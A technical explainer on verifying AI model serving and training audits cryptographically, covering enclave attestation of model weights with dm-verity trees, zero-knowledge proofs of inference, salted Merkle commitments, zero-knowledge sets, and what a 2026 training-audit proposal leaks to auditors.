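Modelwrap comes from Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to AI models running on secure hardware. The description and measurements here are the company's own. Tinfoil runs its models in enclaves, isolated environments that the machine's owner can't look into or alter. When an enclave starts, the hardware signs a report identifying the software it loaded, which is called attestation.

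The server loads the weights from disk only after this, so an ordinary report doesn't cover them. Modelwrap extends the report to include the Merkle root over the weights and the code that will enforce it.

Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model, checks the files, packs them into a read-only disk image and builds a tree over the image. Tinfoil then passes the tree's root to the enclave's operating system in the kernel command line, a list of settings that the system reads when it starts. The signed report covers this list, so a client can compare the root in the report with one it calculates from the public weights.

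#### From disk read to root

The Linux kernel does the checking through dm-verity, a component that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. Its leaves are 4 KB blocks. Each inner node joins 128 hashes instead of two and, at 32 bytes per hash, also fills exactly one block. For 140 GB of weights, there are about 34 million leaves and four levels of hash blocks above them (calculated).

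When the program that runs the model reads part of the weights:

1. dm-verity intercepts the request, fetches the 4 KB block and hashes it.
2. It compares the result with the entry for that position in the hash block one level up.
3. It hashes that hash block, compares the result with the entry above, and continues to the top.
4. It compares the hash of the top block with the root from the kernel command line.

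If everything matches, the program receives the data. Otherwise, the read fails with an error and the program never sees the altered block.

With 128 hashes per node, a path is four whole blocks, or 16 KB, compared with at most 832 bytes in a tree of pairs (calculated). That would be wasteful to send over a network, but here the path stays on the machine. The wide tree should add less to the disk image, 0.79% compared with 1.6% for a tree of pairs (also calculated). Tinfoil measured about 0.8% for the wide tree.

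Loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80% longer with these checks, but once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model runs at full speed. Building the image and tree for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds.

A digital signature on the weight files would be simpler, but the server would normally check it only once, after downloading them. A malicious hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) could alter the disk after that check, and Tinfoil wants to protect against this.

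#### What the client has to trust

The client has to trust the hardware manufacturer. This includes trusting its signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*).

The client must also trust the software in the enclave. According to Tinfoil, the system "cannot read bytes that don't match the committed hash", but this applies only to reads from the protected disk. A server program could load the right weights and then round them to fewer digits, or fetch other weights over the network. The signed report identifies the program, but a client can rule out such behavior only if someone has inspected the source code and confirmed that it produces that program.

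Finally, the client must know that its request reached the machine described in the report. Enclave systems usually put a public key in the report, and the client uses that key to set up an encrypted connection.

### Checking before use or after the reply

Modelwrap stops a wrong block before the model can use it, whereas CommitLLM detects a wrong calculation only if the client asks about it. If a provider used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, a client would need to audit about 300 random replies to have a 95% chance of catching it (calculated). As in audits of training, the provider must not know in advance which replies will be audited. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), another auditing scheme, the auditor poses as an ordinary user and identifies itself only after receiving the reply.

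Modelwrap's tree covers only the stored weights, while CommitLLM also checks the calculations and how the provider picked each token. CommitLLM doesn't rely on special hardware, so someone who distrusts chip manufacturers would prefer it. Modelwrap suits a provider that already uses enclaves and wants to run its usual software unchanged.

### When the weights are secret

CommitLLM needs public weights because the client multiplies them by r to build its key. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains that an auditor can't do this for secret weights with only a commitment to them. The auditor needs the weights themselves, authenticated openings of them, or another kind of proof.

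Modelwrap can work with secret weights, but it then proves less. The owner builds the disk image and can encrypt it so that only an enclave with the right report gets the key, which hides the weights even from Tinfoil. Customers who see the same root each time know that the model hasn't changed, but they can't tell which model it is. An evaluator could test the model in an enclave and publish the root from the enclave's report, so that customers could check that they are using the model that was tested.

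Linking that root to a training record takes more work, because the two cover different bytes. Modelwrap's root covers a disk image, including its file names and layout, while a trainer's root would cover only the weights. Quantising the weights before deployment also changes the bytes. If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the conversion and calculate both roots. If they are secret, a trusted party has to do this, or the provider has to prove in zero knowledge that one set of weights came from the other.

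#### Zero-knowledge proofs of a reply

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a hidden model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, does this for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes. After that, each proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a client can check it in about 17 seconds. The provider needs about 72 times as much GPU time as for ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

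By default, the proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard.

FlashProve's commitment also has a limited lifetime. It hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch (calculated). Solberg's own system, Sable, uses a plain Merkle root that anyone can recompute from public weights and that works for any number of proofs. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that using it with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

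Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, so a provider would have to serve that version. For one 32-billion-weight model, Sable's version agreed with the usual 16-bit model on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions.

Song tries to avoid this by checking random parts of the floating-point calculation that the server actually performed. The weights for those parts stay hidden inside the proof, and the commitment can be reused indefinitely. But the guarantee is much looser. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has tested complete proofs only on small models and has not yet proved that the latest version reveals nothing about the weights.

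## What an opening reveals and what it withholds

When the trainer opened the sixth of eight batches, the auditor received the batch and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The auditor needs the hashes only to recompute the root, but it can keep them, and they depend on the other seven batches. A trainer that wants to protect the rest of its dataset can add a secret salt to each leaf or keep the whole opening inside a zero-knowledge proof.

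| What the auditor learns | Leaf and path | Salted leaf and path | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the batch | All of it | All of it | Only what the trainer proves about it |
| Position | Yes | Yes | Only if the statement includes it |
| Depth of the tree | Yes | Yes | The depth the proof program allows for, which can be larger |
| Sibling hashes | Yes, and it can test guesses against them | Yes, but it cannot test guesses | None |
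| Links between audits | Same root, same leaf, and the same data in other trees | Same root and same leaf | Same root, and same position if public |
| Data sent for one sequence of 2,048 tokens out of 2^30 | 9.2 KB | 16 bytes more | About 200 KB |

The sizes assume four bytes per token, and the last one is the proof size in the 2026 proposal. Hiding the sequence adds little work if the trainer is already proving a training step. Hashing the sequence and checking its path takes about 12,000 constraints with Poseidon, compared with 2.6 × 10^13 for the full step (calculated).

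The depth of a tree can reveal the size of a model. If a path has 24 hashes and each leaf holds 64 KB of weights, there are between 8.4 and 16.8 million leaves, so the model has between 275 and 550 billion two-byte weights (calculated). A trainer could hide the model's size by adding empty branches, but an auditor would recognise the hash of an unsalted empty branch. If the trainer used random bytes instead, the auditor couldn't distinguish them from data the trainer can no longer open.

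With or without a salt, an opened batch comes with proof that it is genuine. Someone who stole the auditor's files could publish the batch with its path, and anyone could check it against the public root. A stolen zero-knowledge proof would not expose the batch.

### Guessing the data behind a hash

An auditor that holds h5 can test any guess at the fifth batch:

```
H(0x00 ‖ guess) = h5 ?
```

If the hashes match, the guess is right, because a different batch with the same hash would be a collision. The auditor can run this test without the trainer's help, and the trainer can't detect it.

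Short records in a fixed format are the easiest to guess. If each leaf contains a nine-digit identity number and a yes-or-no test result, there are two billion possible records. At the speed given earlier for SHA-256, one processor core could hash them all in about 80 seconds (calculated). Anyone holding the leaf hashes could then match each one to a person and a test result.

Long texts are safer because nobody can enumerate all possible pages of text, but this doesn't help if the guesser already has a copy to hash. The guess must match every byte, including the formatting and the points where the trainer cut the text into sequences. Pre-training often packs several documents into one sequence, so a guesser would need all of them in the right order. A fine-tuning example usually stands alone and often follows a template, so it is much easier to guess.

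Guesses are harder to test against hashes higher in the tree. To test one against h78, the auditor must guess both the seventh and the eighth batch. If each has two billion possible values, there are 4 × 10^18 pairs. But if the trainer used a public dataset in its published order, the auditor could confirm half of it with one hash near the top.

The number of leaf hashes the auditor gets depends on the scheme. A Merkle path contains one, the hash of the neighbouring leaf. Berghoff's signed training record gives the auditor a list of hashes covering every training example, so the auditor can test a guessed example against the whole dataset.

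The same test can also be used legitimately, such as by a publisher looking for its own book. Adding salts prevents this too, so the publisher then needs the trainer's cooperation or a separate protocol for finding overlaps.

### One secret salt per leaf

To stop guessing, the trainer gives each batch its own salt, here s5 and s6:

```
h5 = H(0x00 ‖ s5 ‖ batch 5)
h6 = H(0x00 ‖ s6 ‖ batch 6)
```

It now opens the sixth batch by sending the batch, s6 and the usual three hashes. The auditor can check the batch as before but can't test a guess at the fifth batch without s5. If the salt has 128 random bits, even a million GPUs each testing 1.25 billion values per second would need about 9 × 10^15 years to try every possible salt (calculated).

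Each leaf needs its own salt. If all leaves shared one, the first opening would reveal it, and the auditor could go back to guessing the contents of unopened leaves. The salt doesn't weaken binding, since opening the same leaf with a different batch or salt would still require a hash collision.

Storing a 16-byte salt for each of 2^30 leaves takes about 17 GB (calculated). The trainer can avoid this by deriving every salt from a single secret key and the leaf's position. It must then protect the key, because anyone who obtains it can test guesses against every hash they hold. If the trainer loses the key, it can't open any of the leaves.

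#### The same method in digital identity documents

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) is an internet standard that uses salted hashes for signed identity data. An issuer, such as a government office, signs a document that contains hashes in place of a person's name, address and date of birth. The holder can later show one verifier only the address and another only the date of birth.

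The issuer hashes each item's name and value together with a salt. In the standard's example, the name is "family_name", the value is "Möbius" and the salt is a random string. Without the salt, a verifier could find the surname by hashing a list of common surnames. The standard requires a different salt for every item and suggests 128 random bits.

The document contains a flat list of hashes instead of a tree. That works for a few dozen items, but every verifier can see how many there are. The count alone can reveal something, for example if only members of a group have a membership number. Fett and colleagues recommend adding decoy hashes in such cases, which make the document larger. They also require the issuer to hide the original order of named items. A trainer can't shuffle its leaves as freely, because the auditor needs to know which batch belongs to which position.

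Salts don't stop verifiers who share what they received from recognising the same signed document, even if its holder disclosed none of the hidden items. Fett and colleagues suggest issuing many copies with fresh salts and keys, so that the holder can show each verifier a different one. They also advise verifiers not to keep the documents after checking them, partly because leaked data with a valid signature are especially damaging.

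A shared root is usually an advantage in a training audit. Two regulators who see the same root know that the trainer has committed to the same dataset for both. The trainer could prevent them from matching hashes by giving each a separately salted root, but it would then have to prove that both roots cover the same data.

### A formal definition of hiding

*Zero-Knowledge Sets* (Micali, Rabin and Kilian, 2003) defines a commitment as perfectly hiding if the published value has the same probability distribution whatever the message is. Pedersen commitments have this property. They take the form g^m · h^r, where m is the message, r is random, and g and h are public. Because r is random, every possible result is equally likely for every message, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help someone guess the message.

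A bare hash fails this definition because a message has only one possible hash. A salted hash has many, but it protects the message only if it looks random to anyone who doesn't know the salt, which cryptographers generally assume of SHA-256. Collision resistance alone isn't enough. A function that put the last eight bytes of its input in front of the SHA-256 hash would still be collision-resistant, but it would expose those eight bytes.

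Micali and colleagues require zero knowledge for a whole database. A simulator, a program that learns only the answers to the verifier's questions, must be able to produce messages that look like the real ones.

This test distinguishes plain openings from salted ones, although the comparison is not from their paper. With a plain opening, the simulator would have to invent h5 without seeing the fifth batch, and a verifier who guessed that batch correctly would notice the fake. With salted leaves, a random string in place of h5 would pass. But the simulator would still need to know how many hashes to send, so a salted tree hides its contents but not its size.

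#### Zero-knowledge sets also hide the size

Micali and colleagues describe hiding the size of the set as the hardest part of their construction. They start with a sparse tree like the one used for proofs of absence. An ordinary sparse tree reveals the set's size because a verifier can recognise the hashes of empty branches. If about 30 hashes on a path belong to non-empty branches, the set has roughly 2^30 records.

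To prevent this, every node contains a Pedersen commitment with its own base u in place of h. How the prover makes u depends on whether there are any records below the node:

```
commitment:       c = g^m · u^r
records below:    u = h^e    → the prover can open c to only one m
nothing below:    u = g^e    → c = g^(m + e·r), so the prover can open c to any m
```

Suppose, for example, that exponents wrap around at 11. At an empty node the prover chooses e = 3, m = 0 and r = 5, which gives the exponent 0 + 3 × 5 = 15, or 4 after wrapping. It can later claim that m was 6 by giving r = 3, because 6 + 3 × 3 is also 15.

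When a verifier asks about a record that isn't in the set, the prover follows the path to the first empty node and builds a new branch below it. It then opens that node's commitment to match the new branch. Every path therefore has the same length, and the verifier can't tell where the original tree ended. To prove that a record is present, the prover must also reveal each e and show that u = h^e, so it can't use an empty node to invent a record.

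Chase, Healy and colleagues (2009), in *Mercurial Commitments with Applications to Zero-Knowledge Sets*, generalise this idea. Their commitments allow "soft" openings, which don't bind the prover but can't contradict a true opening. Prabhakaran and Xue (2007), in *Statistically Hiding Sets*, propose a variant whose hiding doesn't depend on an efficient simulator.

The extra privacy takes much more computation. The prover needs up to 2k hashes and 2k modular exponentiations per record, where k is the number of levels. With 256 levels and a billion records, that is up to 512 billion of each, compared with about two billion hashes for an ordinary Merkle tree (calculated). A membership proof also contains seven values per level instead of one hash. Micali and colleagues left open whether anyone could update such a set efficiently.

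A zero-knowledge set suits a hospital or publisher that wants to know whether one record is present. It doesn't record the order of training batches, though the version for databases could store each batch under its position. It also hides the number of batches, which would be of limited use in a compute audit because the auditor wants to know, among other things, how much data was used.

### Comparing two trees

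Even without guessing any data, an auditor can learn something by comparing hashes from two trees. Suppose a model has eight layers, with one unsalted leaf per layer, and a company fine-tunes only the last two. The auditor opens the eighth layer before and after:

```
             before       after
h7           3fa2…        91c0…      changed
h56          77be…        77be…      same
h1234        d204…        d204…      same
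```

The auditor now knows that the first six layers stayed frozen, although it opened only the eighth.

If a company claims to have trained its own model, anyone can make the same comparison by building trees over well-known public models and looking for h1234 in them. A match would identify the base model. A match requires the same leaf size, order and number format that the company used, so failing to find one proves little.

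In full pre-training, nearly every leaf changes at every step, so comparing leaf hashes between steps reveals less. During fine-tuning, however, parts of the embedding table can stay unchanged. In a model the width of Llama 3.1 405B, a 64 KB leaf contains the rows for two tokens. If the optimiser changes a row only after its token has appeared in a batch, an unchanged leaf hash shows that neither token has appeared yet.

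Fresh salts for every checkpoint prevent these comparisons. If the trainer derives salts from a key, the derivation must include the checkpoint's number as well as the leaf's position, or unchanged leaves will keep the same hashes. The trainer then has to rehash the whole model even when it changed only one layer. It also loses an easy way to show that a layer stayed frozen and has to prove that separately.

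### How plain openings add up

An auditor can combine openings from different audits under the same root. Suppose a dataset has 2^20 sequences, about a million, and each audit opens 10,000 at random. The table shows the calculated expected totals.

| Audits | Sequences the auditor has read | Other sequences whose leaf hash it has | Sequences with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 98.1% |
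| 12 | 10.9% | 9.7% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 61.6% | 23.6% | 14.7% |

Salts protect the sequences in the third column from guessing, but they don't protect those in the second. The trainer can limit those only by capping the number of openings or using zero-knowledge proofs.

Weights would leak much faster. In the 2026 proposal, the checker samples 4,605 entries of a matrix product, and each entry needs one row of inputs and one column of weights. For a product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, a plain opening would give the auditor about 89% of the input rows and a quarter of the weight table in one check. Ten checks of the same table would reveal 94% of its columns (all three shares are calculated). Weights change only slightly from one step to the next, so the auditor could combine columns from nearby steps into a close copy of the table.

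The proposal avoids this by doing all these checks inside the zkVM. The formal privacy claim by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues covers proofs made one after another in a single audit session, but not sessions running at the same time, as might happen if several countries audited one training run.

### What the 2026 proposal makes public

According to the formal analysis in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the following become public:

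- the opening commitment and the roots published during training
- hyperparameters, including the number of steps and the training schedule
- the network device's tags
- the sizes of the proofs
- the sampled positions, once the audit seed is open
- whether each proof passed

The auditor never receives the weights, activations or gradients, and sees only a hash of arch_spec, the description of the training step. The analysis also treats the dataset, optimiser state and raw network traffic as private. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that outsiders could infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate size, which the trainer would already have to disclose under the relevant rules.

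The running total used for compute limits could reveal more than that, though the proposal doesn't discuss this. The total is public, so subtracting its value at one step from its value at the next gives the number of operations in a step. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. At 3.8 × 10^20 operations and 156 million tokens per step, the model would have about 406 billion weights (calculated). If the count is exact, a competitor could also calculate the count for many combinations of width, depth and attention heads, and keep those that match. The trainer could prevent this by passing a hidden total from one proof to the next and proving only that it stays below the limit.

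#### Does the hash of the architecture description hide it?

The privacy argument relies on "the hiding of the private commitments". But the same appendix describes the tensor and weight commitments as Merkle-style and requires only that they be binding. It doesn't require salts in the leaves or a random value in the hash of arch_spec. The test below is an independent analysis of that gap and doesn't come from the proposal.

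The description is a structured file, and many of its fields have few plausible values. A competitor might try 32 model widths, 64 widths for the inner layers, 8 numbers of attention heads, 5 numbers of key-value heads, 4 activation functions and 4 optimisers. That makes about 1.3 million combinations. If the file is 10 KB long and a GPU hashes 80 GB per second, one GPU could test them all in less than a fifth of a second. Even if the other fields multiplied the number of combinations by a million, the search would take about two days (all calculated).

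The competitor would also need the exact file format, which the public proof checker would largely reveal. They would have to get every field right at once, including details such as the attention software version. That makes the attack harder for a stranger than for a former employee who knows most of the setup.

The seeds in arch_spec could protect it. A secret seed with 128 random bits would work as a salt, but the proposal doesn't set a minimum length or require the seed to be random. A single 32-bit seed would be too short, because a thousand GPUs could test every such seed with all 1.3 million combinations in about eight days (calculated). A common seed value such as 42 would give almost no protection.

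The other parts of the opening commitment are harder to guess because each root covers a collection. The dataset root is exposed if the trainer used a public dataset in a known order. The root over the starting weights is exposed if the run began from a public model, or if someone can guess the architecture, the method for generating random weights and the seed. Later weight roots are much safer because a guesser would need to repeat the training or already have the weights.

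The repair is simple. The trainer adds a 32-byte secret random value to arch_spec and publishes each root in this form:

```
published value = H(root ‖ r)
```

The proposal checks Merkle paths only inside proofs, so the auditor never sees a sibling hash. The trainer therefore needs only one random value per root rather than a salt for every leaf. Each root then adds about 75 constraints to a proof that uses it. Where one layer's output root must equal the next layer's input root, the trainer must use the same random value for both so that the auditor can still compare them.

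#### Guesses about network traffic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider guessing for network traffic. In their formal analysis, the network device calculates each tag with a secret key, so an auditor who knows the likely traffic patterns can't test them against the tag. But the main text and the two-machine example use an ordinary SHA-256 tree, whose root has no such protection. Anyone building the device needs to reconcile the two versions first.

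The device also has access to the traffic itself. In the proposal's tests of deterministic training, each GPU held part of the model and received the other parts when it needed them. Those tests used a single machine, but if a large cluster splits the model across machines in the same way, the weights will pass through the device. In the stronger version of the protocol, the auditor owns the device but must not see the traffic or the secret key. The privacy analysis assumes that both stay hidden and excludes a compromised device. Both sides would need to inspect the hardware before installing it and be able to detect tampering afterwards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include tamper-evident packaging in their goals for the device.
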